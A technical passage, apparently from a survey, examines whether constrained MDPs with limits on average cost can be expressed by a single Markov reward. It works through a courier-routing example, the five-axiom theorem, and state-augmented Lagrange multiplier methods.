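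In the example of the courier with three routes, no function of a single expected return can reproduce ConSat's ranking. Such a function ranks policies equally whenever they have the same return. ConSat ranks policies within the limit equally if they have the same reward, and policies over the limit equally if they have the same cost, and no single return produces both sets of ties.

ConSat is easy to write as a function of two expected returns. If a policy's first return reaches the threshold c, its score is its second return minus the lowest possible second return, which is never negative. Otherwise, its score is its first return minus c, which is always negative. This function is an objective in outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, and the other seven formalisms in the last two rows can express everything outer multi-objective reinforcement learning can.

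Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general. Constrained problems are a manageable part of this class, since a linear program solves them when the environment is known. They also need far fewer rewards. ConSat needs two, whereas outer multi-objective learning may need one for every combination of state, action and next state to express everything that a function of the occupancy measure can. With ten states and two actions, that is 200 rewards.

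The convex MDPs of Zahavy and colleagues are a narrower class that also includes constrained problems. In a CMDP, the agent can minimise a function that equals minus the reward when the policy meets the limits and infinity otherwise. This function is convex because any mixture of feasible policies is feasible. Other problems in the class include imitating an expert's occupancy measure and exploring as evenly as possible.

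Convex MDPs can express some goals that CMDPs can only approximate. For example, a designer may be equally happy with any occupancy measure within a certain distance of an expert's. These measures form a rounded region, while a finite number of cost limits always gives a region with flat sides.

A constrained problem belongs to this class only if we treat it as a search for the best policy. ConSat's full ranking of policies is not convex, even for the original courier. It ranks every policy with p even slightly above 0.25 as worse than p = 0, but a finite convex function can't jump partway through the range of p. A convex function that is infinite above the limit would tie all the policies there, whereas ConSat ranks them by cost.

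### What limits cannot express

As in the two-state world, a limit on expected cost can't separate two policies with the same occupancy measure. Suppose one shuttling courier tosses a coin to choose the road for each outward trip and always returns by the other road, while a second tosses a coin for every trip. Each uses each road half the time in each direction, so all their expected costs are equal. But the first always does what the dispatcher wants, and the second only half the time. The first courier has to remember which road it took, so it falls outside the main comparison by Subramani and colleagues. They point out that if such policies are included, a reward machine can separate some policies with the same occupancy measure.

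Other goals are about what the agent *could* do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". To define such tasks, they let the reward depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the state and action.

An ordinary reward can replace a modal one in any single known environment. In this example, the designer can find every state with no way back and penalise entering it. But Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward gives the right ranking in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition probabilities never affects the ranking.

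Adding limits does not solve this. Suppose a courier's policy is to enter a yard and work there forever without trying to leave. In one building the gate opens from the inside, and in another it locks behind the courier. The courier visits the same states and takes the same actions in both buildings, so it has the same expected reward and costs. A CMDP with fixed costs and limits must therefore allow this policy in both buildings or in neither, but the task allows it only in the first, where the courier could still leave.

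Skalse and Abate think it is reasonable to ask for one reward that works in every environment, because reinforcement learning is meant for environments the designer does not know in detail. But this is a demanding requirement, and some ordinary tasks do not meet it either. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all. A designer with a reliable map of the environment, or an agent that learns one, could also work out which states the agent cannot come back from and set the costs accordingly.

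### Whether the full ordering matters

Requiring a reward to reproduce a whole ordering of policies may seem excessive, because a designer deploys only one policy and has little reason to care how the reward ranks two that nobody would use. For example, ConSat ranks a courier that takes the short route on 80% of trips above one that takes it on 90%, though both are far over the limit. If only the best policy matters, a single reward fails only when every optimal policy under the constraint is randomised.

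Skalse and Abate reply that training often can't find the best policy in a complex environment, such as those in robotics, so the reward has to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce instead. Abel and colleagues make a related point about a grid with a goal and a fire. An instruction to reach the goal as quickly as possible doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

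In the example of the courier with three routes, if training stops a little short of the best policy, the courier may still take the short route on 10% of trips. This breaks the limit, but someone choosing by penalised score would still prefer this courier to one that always takes the long route.

Still, this argument shows only that the reward must correctly rank the policies that training is likely to produce, not every policy. Even a correct ranking of every policy would not guarantee good training, because two rewards that produce the same ranking can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. Abel and colleagues set this issue aside.

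ConSat may also be stricter than most designers want. A courier that aims for 25% and ends up at 26% ranks below one that never takes the short route. A designer who would accept 26% does not have the preferences that ConSat defines, so the theorem about ConSat does not apply directly to that designer's goal. The result about optimal policies avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the other policies rank.

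## Whether constrained goals refute the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is an informal claim about "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". The courier's goal of earning as much as it can while keeping its average cost to at most 0.25 looks like a counterexample, because no single reward makes the right policy the only optimal one. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a limit on average cost is a goal that a reasonable designer could have.

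### Szepesvári's verdict

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári considers two readings of Sutton's reward hypothesis. The first, which is advice about research, is that progress will be fastest if people concentrate on problems with one objective. The second is that one reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Constrained problems contradict the second reading, and Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is "limiting" unless the problem has no constraints on value.

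Szepesvári still thinks researchers should study single-reward problems first. Once the weights on the costs are fixed, a constrained problem becomes a single-reward problem, so a single-reward method can improve the policy while a second procedure keeps adjusting the weights. Better single-reward methods therefore help with constrained problems too. He sees this as support for a general rule of understanding simple problems before complex ones, but says researchers should apply the rule in moderation.

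This is a good argument about the order of research, but it doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true. It is also weaker when the costs have different discount factors, because a single weighted reward can't then replace them. Szepesvári cites Feinberg's theorem that even checking whether limits on such costs can all hold at once is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

### Five conditions on a goal

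Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The goal makes no reference to the environment, which only determines which histories can happen. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce such a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

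- *Completeness.* Given any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* Mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the designer prefers.
- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
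- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. A preference that satisfies them is equivalent to giving each whole history a number and maximising the average of that number. The fifth lets the designer split the number into rewards for single steps, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have since published a formal version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

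Without the fifth axiom, the designer can still reward each step by the amount it adds to the value of the history so far, but calculating this reward may require the entire history. Bowling and colleagues attribute counterexamples like the dispatcher's two roads to a violation of the fifth axiom, which is why it was enough to record which road the courier took on the way out. A limit on expected cost can instead violate independence and continuity. Making the reward depend on the past doesn't fix those violations, because the expected total reward is still an average over histories.

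The theorem concerns whether a reward can reproduce a goal's whole ranking. A goal that violates an axiom can still have the same best policy as some reward, as happens when a constraint is binding but a deterministic policy is optimal.

### How a limit reverses a preference

Bowling and colleagues use an environment with two actions, L and R, and four possible histories to show that constrained goals can violate the axioms. The agent must maximize its expected reward while keeping its expected constraint score at 0 or above.

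| History | Reward | Constraint score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, and option B is LL for certain. A meets the limit and B doesn't, so the designer prefers A. The next step mixes each of them half and half with option C, which is RR for certain.

| Option | Expected reward | Expected score | Meets the limit? |
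|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with B earns twice as much, so the designer now prefers B's mixture to A's. Independence rules out this reversal. It happens because C scores better than the limit requires, which offsets B's bad score, while A already meets the limit without C.

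The preferences of the courier's designer reverse in the same way. The designer prefers always taking the long route to always taking the short one, because always taking the short route breaks the limit. Now suppose the designer mixes each policy with the long route, giving the long route three-quarters of the weight. The first policy is unchanged and earns 6. The second now takes the short route on a quarter of trips, meets the limit and earns 7, so the designer prefers it.

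Any goal whose best policy has to randomise violates independence. If A is at least as good as B, independence implies that the order holds after both are mixed with A. Mixing A with itself gives A, so A is at least as good as any mixture of A and B, and randomising between them is never necessary.

The designer's ranking violates continuity, which requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be as before, let B be an even chance of LR or RR, and let C be LL. A earns 0.5 and B earns 0, both with a score of exactly 0, while C breaks the limit, so the designer ranks A first, B second and C last. Any mixture that contains C has a negative score and ranks below B, and the only mixture without C is A itself, which ranks above B. No mixture is therefore exactly as good as B.

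Bowling and colleagues name RR as the third option here and call it infeasible, but their table gives RR a score of 1. RR is therefore feasible and earns the same as B, so the designer is indifferent between them and continuity holds. They also mix B with C and compare the result with A, which is not the comparison in the axiom. The error about RR remains in their revised version. Their conclusion is still correct, because continuity fails when LL is the third option.

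### Giving up continuity alone

Independence matters more than continuity for how the best policy behaves. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies goals that satisfy independence but not continuity. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who showed that such preferences amount to maximising a list of utilities in strict order of priority. The second utility matters only when two options tie on the first. For example, an agent that puts safety first gives up any amount of reward for a slightly lower chance of disaster, but picks the more rewarding of two equally safe routes.

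No single number can represent this ranking, because no gain in reward makes up for any loss of safety. Yet Shakerinava and colleagues prove that every finite, discounted problem of this kind has a stationary deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Ordinary MDPs also have such a policy, but constrained ones may not. So the failure of independence explains why constrained MDPs can require randomised policies and why their best policy can change with the starting distribution.

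Strict priorities cannot replace a limit that allows some cost. A courier that puts cost first always takes the long route and earns 6, as it would under a limit of 0. A designer who sets the limit at 0.25 is willing to accept some cost in exchange for reward. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such objectives may be less common in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

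### Is it irrational to break independence?

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems "do not always respect our notion of 'goals and purposes'". One can read this as a limit on the reward hypothesis or as a reason not to count constrained problems as proper goals. Their theorem doesn't settle which reading is right, because they assume that people can express their goals rationally.

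They defend the independence axiom with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an equally weighted coin that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. They acknowledge that people historically found the axiom implausible and were therefore sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's results.

Another defence is that a designer who reapplies the limit after the coin lands will want to undo the original choice. In the first example, B is LL for certain, and the designer chooses half B and half C over half A and half C. If the coin comes up B and the designer applies the limit afresh, A looks better than B, so the designer will want to switch. But a designer who always switches ends up with half A and half C, the option the designer turned down. For the same reason, the agent in the two-state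 world lost half its reward when it reconsidered its plan partway through a run.

The reply is that the limit applies to the average over all runs, not to what remains after the coin lands. Runs that come up C stay far enough under the limit to offset the runs that come up B. A designer who sticks to the plan loses nothing. This seems right for a fleet that makes thousands of deliveries, where the average can be measured. It is less convincing for a robot that will make only one delivery, since no other trips can offset a bad one.

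A defender of single rewards can also argue that a limit stands in for an unstated exchange rate. Whoever chose 0.25 presumably weighed the harm of crowded trips against the value of quick deliveries. If each crowded trip does harm worth 3 units of reward, the short route is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and the courier should always take it. If the harm is worth 5, the short route is worth 5 and the courier should never take it. Taking the short route on a quarter of trips is not the best choice in either case.

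Uncertainty about the exchange rate doesn't by itself justify the limit. A designer who thinks 3 and 5 are equally likely can use the average, 4, at which every policy ties. Any other average favours one route. To prefer a mixture, the designer has to care about something besides expected value, such as the largest possible loss from a wrong choice.

| Policy | Loss if the harm is 3 | Loss if the harm is 5 | Worst loss |
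|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always long | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A designer who wants to keep the worst loss small will randomise, and many cautious people would find that sensible. But this preference also violates the independence axiom, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks rationality requires that axiom.

The exchange-rate argument assumes that every crowded trip does the same harm. Suppose instead that a few trips hardly bother anyone but many make the corridor unusable, so that the average harm per delivery is 8p², where p is the share of deliveries that use the short route. The designer then wants to maximise 6 + 4p − 8p², which is highest at p = 0.25. If p is the share that the fleet actually sends through the corridor on a given day, this preference satisfies the first four axioms when applied to the whole day's deliveries. But it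 can't be written as a fixed reward for each trip, because the harm of one more trip depends on how many others there have been. Some limits that look irrational for a single trip may therefore be sensible summaries of a goal on a larger scale.

So the axioms don't settle whether a limit is a legitimate goal. Abel, who helped prove the five-axiom theorem, and Ho list constrained goals among those that go beyond Markov rewards. They leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt.

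### The exchange over *Reward is enough*

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes a related hypothesis, that the pursuit of reward can account for intelligence and all the abilities it involves. Sutton's earlier hypothesis is about what goals are, whereas this one is about how abilities such as perception and language could arise.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to the assumption that reward is a single number. They quote an example in which an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Constrained goals don't refute this example, because an agent might acquire these abilities from a single reward even if some of the goals people want to give it require a constraint.

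The disagreement about multiple objectives bears more directly on constraints. Silver and colleagues say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that solving the general problem of maximising cumulative reward also solves its special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They also point out that some of the available trade-offs are not the best choice under any weighted sum.

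To see why, suppose the courier has a third route with a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 0.25, and is not allowed to randomise. The new route is now the best choice under a cost limit of 0.25. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, it beats the long route only if λ is below 2 and the short route only if λ is above about 4.67, so no penalty makes it the best of the three.

This objection is correct about weighted sums, but it doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a Markov reward that isn't a weighted sum can make the new route the best choice. If the courier may randomise, it can also earn 7 at the same cost by mixing the old routes, so the designer no longer wants the new one. The argument from constrained problems with randomised optima is stronger because it rules out every Markov reward.

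Vamplew and colleagues are right, by definition, about which problem is more general. But Szepesvári's point about reusing methods supports part of Silver and colleagues' argument.

### Drives and survival budgets

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Animals need food, water and company, and avoid pain. Even if the brain values all of these on a common scale, their relative weights change with context. For example, food is worth more to a hungry animal. They take this as evidence against a single objective.

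But hunger can be part of the state, so a single reward can value food more when the animal is hungry. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept this reply, though they too think reward is the wrong model of an organism's goals. They argue that the *form* of a drive is hard to express as a single reward. Body temperature and similar variables have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds and has no reason to maximise them. They describe "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget" as a constrained MDP, which can violate the independence axiom and may require the animal to randomise, for example by foraging half the time.

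That follows if animals have such a budget. But a limit on an expectation is an odd model of a lethal temperature, which kills the individual animal that reaches it, whatever the average over other animals or other days. An animal that maximised its chance of surviving to reproduce would also avoid lethal temperatures, with one objective and no budget. Hamidi and Deacon need evidence that animals stop trying to reduce risk once it falls below some level, and the existence of lethal limits doesn't provide this.

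They argue separately against completeness. Evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank, such as grass and grasshoppers, so they think no reward can represent what evolution produces. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Such goals may well be a problem for the hypothesis, but constraints pose a different one, because ConSat compares every pair of policies and still no single reward reproduces it.

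### Laws, unknown exchange rates and accountability

Designers often don't choose the limit themselves. A law or safety standard may set it, and the people who wrote the rule may never have said how much reward would justify breaking it. Subtracting the expected fine from the reward treats the law as a price, as in OpenAI's example of a self-driving car that earns enough to pay for its collisions. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) instead uses the reward for the agent's mission and a separate logical constraint for the norm it must obey. The paper sides with critics of the reward hypothesis. Keeping a norm separate is a sensible way to write it down, but it doesn't show that a single reward couldn't produce the same behaviour. For instance, a large enough penalty is sufficient to enforce a ban on entering a room when the environment is known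 and the agent can avoid the room.

Vamplew and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping objectives separate. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably not ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. Whoever is responsible needs to see what would be sacrificed under each choice. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which the agent computes policies for many possible trade-offs, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and adjust the choice. After an accident, reviewers can find out which trade-off the car made and what it would have done under another. An agent with a single reward can report little more than that its action had the highest expected reward.

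This is a strong case for recording costs separately, and it is consistent with Ramirez and colleagues' point that a change to a limit is easier to notice than a change to a penalty. The case holds even if the reward hypothesis is true. A designer could believe that every goal has an equivalent reward and still prefer limits, because people can discuss and check them.

The random policies that constraints can produce also raise a problem of accountability. Szepesvári points out that if a website's content is chosen at random for each visitor, people will ask who is accountable and how anyone could explain the outcome. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choice reproducible but don't provide a reason for it. The same problem would arise if a courier used a random draw to send one in four parcels through a crowd.

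A designer who bans randomising for this reason weakens the counterexample, because every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markov reward. But the ban lowers the original courier's reward from 7 to 6 and, in larger problems, makes the best permitted policy much harder to find. Szepesvári shows that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, whereas the same check for randomised policies with a shared discount factor is a linear program. The designer would have to find the best permitted policy before choosing a single reward that makes it optimal.

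## What changes when the agent has more state or a changing reward

A courier that makes many deliveries can stay within its limit by taking the short route on every fourth trip instead of choosing routes at random. To do so, it has to keep a count of its trips, which the original state doesn't include. The result that no Markov reward singles out a randomised policy assumes that the states, actions and reward are fixed.

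A reward can produce the rota if the agent has more state or the reward changes over time. If the state includes a count from 1 to 4, the designer can give a reward of 1 for taking the short route at 4 and the long route at 1, 2 and 3, which makes the rota the only best policy. Without a count, the designer can vary the reward, with a penalty of 3 per unit of cost on every fourth trip and 5 on the others. But in both cases the designer has to know in advance that the short route should be taken on a quarter of trips, and a useful method has to work out that share from the limit.

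### A multiplier that keeps running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who devised the monitoring problem, add the Lagrange multiplier λ to the state. During training, their algorithm samples many values of λ and holds each one fixed while the agent learns from the reward r − λ(c − d). The agent can use any ordinary reinforcement learning method. This produces one policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs. In the courier example, the policy takes the short route when λ is below 4 and the long route when λ is above 4.

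Once training is over, the agent starts with λ = 0 and divides its time into epochs of equal length. After each epoch k it updates the multiplier:

λₖ₊₁ = max( 0, λₖ + η (ĉₖ − d) )

Here ĉₖ is the average cost per step during the epoch, d is the limit on that average, and η (eta) is the step size. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Each requirement has its own multiplier. If the requirement is that a reward must reach a threshold, the update uses the shortfall in place of the excess cost.

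Suppose each delivery is one epoch, each short trip costs exactly 1, and η = 1. The courier takes the short route on its first six trips, and each raises λ by 0.75, bringing it to 4.5. Each long trip then lowers λ by 0.25 until the short route is the better choice again. From then on, the courier takes the short route on one trip in four, regardless of how it breaks the tie at λ = 4.

As long as λ never reaches 0, it equals η times the total cost above the limit so far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore describe it as a memory of the deficit. The floor at 0 limits how much credit the agent can build up by staying below the limit. Without the floor, a courier that took the long route a thousand times while the corridor was closed could then take the short route hundreds of times in a row.

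The courier never makes up for its first six trips. Because λ stays near 4, the total cost stays about 4 above what the limit allows, though the effect on the average shrinks over time. With η = 0.1, the courier would start with 54 short trips, and the lasting excess would be about 40.

### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the expected long-run reward is within ηB²/2 of the best constrained reward, where B is the largest possible difference between one step's cost and its limit. For the courier, B is 0.75, so the gap is at most 0.28 when η = 1 and 0.028 when η = 0.1. A smaller step size η therefore guarantees a reward closer to the best, but the courier exceeds its cost limit for longer at the start.

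The theorem requires the agent to use a policy that is exactly optimal for the current multiplier. It also requires the same two conditions as strong duality, Slater's condition and bounded rewards and costs, and assumes that the average measured in each epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. The assumption about unbiased estimates is the least realistic, because the average over a short epoch depends on where the agent starts. A variant of the theorem replaces it with sufficiently long epochs and a further condition on the dual function D(λ).

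The guarantee on cost holds because the multiplier λ accumulates past excess cost. The total excess is never more than λ/η, so it can keep growing in proportion to time only if λ grows without bound. The multiplier stays bounded because a large λ makes the agent choose policies that bring the cost back under the limit.

For the reward, recall that the best policy for any λ has a Lagrangian at least as high as the best constrained reward. The reward in epoch k can therefore fall short by at most λₖ(d − ĉₖ), on average. Squaring the update gives

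λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² − 2η λₖ(d − ĉₖ) + η²B²

Adding this up over many epochs, and using the fact that a square can't be negative, shows that the average of λₖ(d − ĉₖ) is at most ηB²/2 in the long run. (With m requirements the gap can be m times as large if B bounds each one separately, as the theorem states. The proof treats B as a bound on all of them together.)

The theorem doesn't imply that any single policy along the way is close to optimal. At every moment the courier follows either "always short" or "always long", and neither is the constrained optimum. If the designer stops the updates and keeps the current policy, the guarantee no longer applies. If only one policy is best at the optimal multiplier, however, the agent's policy does approach the constrained optimum.

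### The monitoring experiments

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the method on the three-region monitoring problem for 1,000 epochs of ten steps each, with η = 0.5. Near the end of the run, the agent always returned from region 1 to region 0. At epoch 989 the multiplier for region 1 rose above 1, and the policy switched to always staying in region 1. Ten steps can't be divided into exact thirds, so no epoch had exactly the required third of its steps in region 1, but the average over all the epochs was a third.

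They compared this with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy and the multiplier together instead of learning a policy for every multiplier beforehand. It also met the requirements on average. But after the multiplier rose above 1, at around epoch 382,000, the policy did not switch until about epoch 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do. A policy that already covers every multiplier avoids this delay. The two experiments used different step sizes, so their epoch counts are not directly comparable.

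In a larger test, the agent moved around a 10 × 10 square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each. Every run met all four requirements, usually with plenty to spare, though the requirements added up to only half of the agent's time. There was no main reward to maximise, so this experiment tests the guarantee on requirements but not the one on reward.

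### Averaging policies against a changing reward

The reward in the title of Zahavy and colleagues' paper, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, is a changing one, and they use it only to find the solution. Their method is a game between two algorithms. In each round, a "cost player" assigns a cost to every state-action pair, and a "policy player" finds a policy that minimizes the expected cost, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The cost player then uses the occupancy measures from all earlier rounds to choose new costs. After K rounds, the method returns the average of the K occupancy measures.

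In a constrained problem, the cost player only chooses the multiplier. The courier's policy in each round is then usually "always short" or "always long", but if a quarter of the rounds produce "always short", the average over all rounds is the constrained optimum.

The average works because the policy player tries to raise the Lagrangian while the cost player tries to lower it. The policy player's response always has a Lagrangian of at least 7, the courier's best constrained reward. With a good learning algorithm, the cost player does almost as well, on average, as the best single multiplier chosen in hindsight, falling short by a small amount δ. Since the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, the average occupancy measure has a Lagrangian of at least 7 − δ at every multiplier the cost player could have used.

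Suppose the multiplier λ can range from 0 to 8, and let p be the average share of short trips. At λ = 0 the Lagrangian is 6 + 4p, so p is at least 0.25 − δ/4. At λ = 8 it is 8 − 4p, so p is at most 0.25 + δ/4. No single multiplier gives both bounds, but together they force p towards 0.25 as δ shrinks. Zahavy and colleagues describe algorithms whose error falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make the error about ten times smaller.

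It is important to average the occupancy measures and not the action probabilities. In the monitoring problem, an agent can meet the requirements by dividing its time among three kinds of behaviour:

- For two thirds of the time, it returns to region 0 at every chance and visits regions 1 and 2 equally often.
- For a sixth of the time, it stays in region 1.
- For a sixth of the time, it stays in region 2.

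Averaging the action probabilities gives an agent that stays in region 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 at each step. It spends about 27% of its time in each, less than the required third. Averaging the occupancy measures and then dividing by each state's total gives the correct probability of staying, 1/2.

When the occupancy measures fit in a table, the designer can deploy one fixed, randomised policy and discard the multiplier. This is much harder with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their policies, and that storing every network from training is impractical.

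### Putting the cost so far into the state

Another approach adds the remaining cost budget to the state instead of a multiplier. In *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), each run starts with a budget equal to the limit, and each cost is subtracted as it occurs. The agent receives its usual reward until it overspends, and a large penalty at every step after that. With an infinite penalty, the best policy earns the most reward of any policy that stays within budget with probability one, provided that such a policy exists.

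Knowing the remaining budget helps the agent use it. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from an agent balancing a double pendulum but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. An agent that sees its remaining budget can also work with a new limit after training by starting with a different budget.

A limit on each delivery is stricter than the limit in a CMDP. A courier with a budget of 0.25 for a single delivery can never take the short route, because one trip on that route has a cost of 1.

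*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses a milder penalty that is meant to handle limits on expected cost too. The state includes the cost so far, and the reward is unchanged while the run stays within the limit. At the step where the run exceeds the limit, the reward drops by λ times the whole cost so far, and at each later step it drops by λ times that step's cost. A run with total cost D therefore scores its ordinary reward if D is within the limit, and that reward minus λD if not. The Lagrangian penalizes cost even on runs that stay within the limit.

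The paper's example has two high-cost routes, each with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a low-cost route with a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, and the agent must choose each route at least 10% of the time. With the new penalty, a high-cost route is worth 8 − 5λ and the low-cost route is still worth 3, so the agent prefers the low-cost route once λ is above 1. With the Lagrangian, the low-cost route is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers it only once λ is above 2.5.

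Past these thresholds, both methods choose the low-cost route 80% of the time, giving an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 3.4. (Jiang and colleagues give the cost as 3.8, which doesn't match their own numbers.) But the best policy for an expected-cost limit of 4 takes a high-cost route half the time and earns 5.5. Neither method finds this policy, because the agent makes its only choice before any cost has accumulated, when the extra state contains no useful information.

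Jiang and colleagues' theorem on expected cost is consistent with this. It guarantees that a large enough λ keeps the expected cost within the limit, but not that the resulting policy is the best one that meets the limit. The required λ can also be infinite if some policy's cost equals the limit on every run.

In simulated navigation tasks with a total cost limit of 15, their method earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization earned about as much but exceeded the limit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because their agent also had a rule against actions whose estimated total cost was over the limit.

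### Does extra state make constraints unnecessary?

If the right extra state turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one, unconstrained learning might seem just as expressive. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, provide good evidence for this view. They add a variable z to the state, equal to the total excess cost so far, and use a reward that never changes:

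r(s, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

Here z′ is the excess after the current step. The function Φ is 0 when the agent is under its limit and rises more steeply as the excess grows, up to a maximum slope. When we add up the rewards, all the Φ terms cancel except the last, so the total is the original reward minus Φ of the final excess. The slope of Φ works like a multiplier that depends on the state.

Suppose we rescale the courier's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and use the settings Yu and colleagues recommend for 10,000 deliveries. The limit allows 2,500 short trips, and a courier that maximises the new reward takes 2,512 or 2,513. The courier is solving an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, and the solution is very close to the constrained optimum.

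Yu and colleagues prove that an agent learning in an unknown environment does nearly as well. With high probability, its total lost reward and total excess cost over T steps both grow roughly in proportion to √T, so their per-step averages approach zero. However, the state space is much larger, because the variable z can take up to 4T^(3/2) + 1 values, or about 23 million for the 32,000 steps in their experiments.

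So the objection is right that the impossibility result depends on what the state includes. Constraints still aren't redundant, because the designer has to specify a cost and a limit, which now determine how z changes rather than forming a separate condition. The goal is also slightly different, since Yu and colleagues score the total cost of one long run, whereas a CMDP limits an expectation over runs. Their goal therefore satisfies the independence axiom, while a CMDP's goal may violate it.

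The difference is clearest for a courier that makes a single delivery, because it has no earlier costs to record. The designer could instead add a random number from 1 to 4 to the state and reward the courier for taking the short route only when the number is 1. This makes the right behaviour uniquely optimal, but it moves the randomness from the policy to the state, and the designer again has to know in advance how often the courier should take the short route.

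The state could also include the entire history, so that a reward could depend on anything that has happened. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from such rewards in general, because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. With 20 state-action pairs, there can be about 10 trillion ten-step histories.

### Keeping the multiplier in deployment

Updating the multiplier after training is also useful in practice. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) simulates software that saves energy by switching off parts of a mobile network, with a limit on the share of users who get poor service. An earlier method from the same group discarded the multiplier after training, so each service requirement needed its own policy. The new method keeps updating the multiplier from measured service,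 so the same neural networks can handle different requirements without retraining.

One policy then saved about as much energy as three policies, each trained for a different requirement, and about seven percentage points more than the earlier method when traffic was light. Ko and colleagues also paired the software with separately trained versions of a second program that spreads traffic across the network. In all 20 pairings, the share of users with poor service stayed within 0.005 of the target without retraining. Because the share could be slightly above the target, they had to set the target a little below the real limit to meet that limit every time.

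These benefits depend on measuring the cost for as long as the system runs. If the courier's corridor camera fails and the measured cost drops to 0, λ soon falls below 4 and the robot takes the short route on every trip, whereas a fixed policy would keep choosing routes as it did before the failure.

The policy also has to be good at every multiplier value it may encounter. *Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) notes that a method that learns offline and updates only the multipliers online needs a flexible enough network and training that covers the multiplier values that arise in use. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) points out that with a fixed step size, the multiplier stays within some distance of its optimal value but doesn't converge to it. Shrinking the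 steps over time allows convergence, but the multiplier then responds slowly when conditions change.

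## What a limit on average cost leaves unprotected

The courier's best policy within its limit sends one parcel in four through the crowded corridor. If each such trip has a cost of exactly 1, a quarter of the runs exceed the limit of 0.25 by a factor of four, and the rest have zero cost. The policy is still optimal because the constraint applies only to the average. Harmless runs can offset disastrous ones, and within a run, low costs early on can offset high costs later.

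### Disastrous runs behind a safe average

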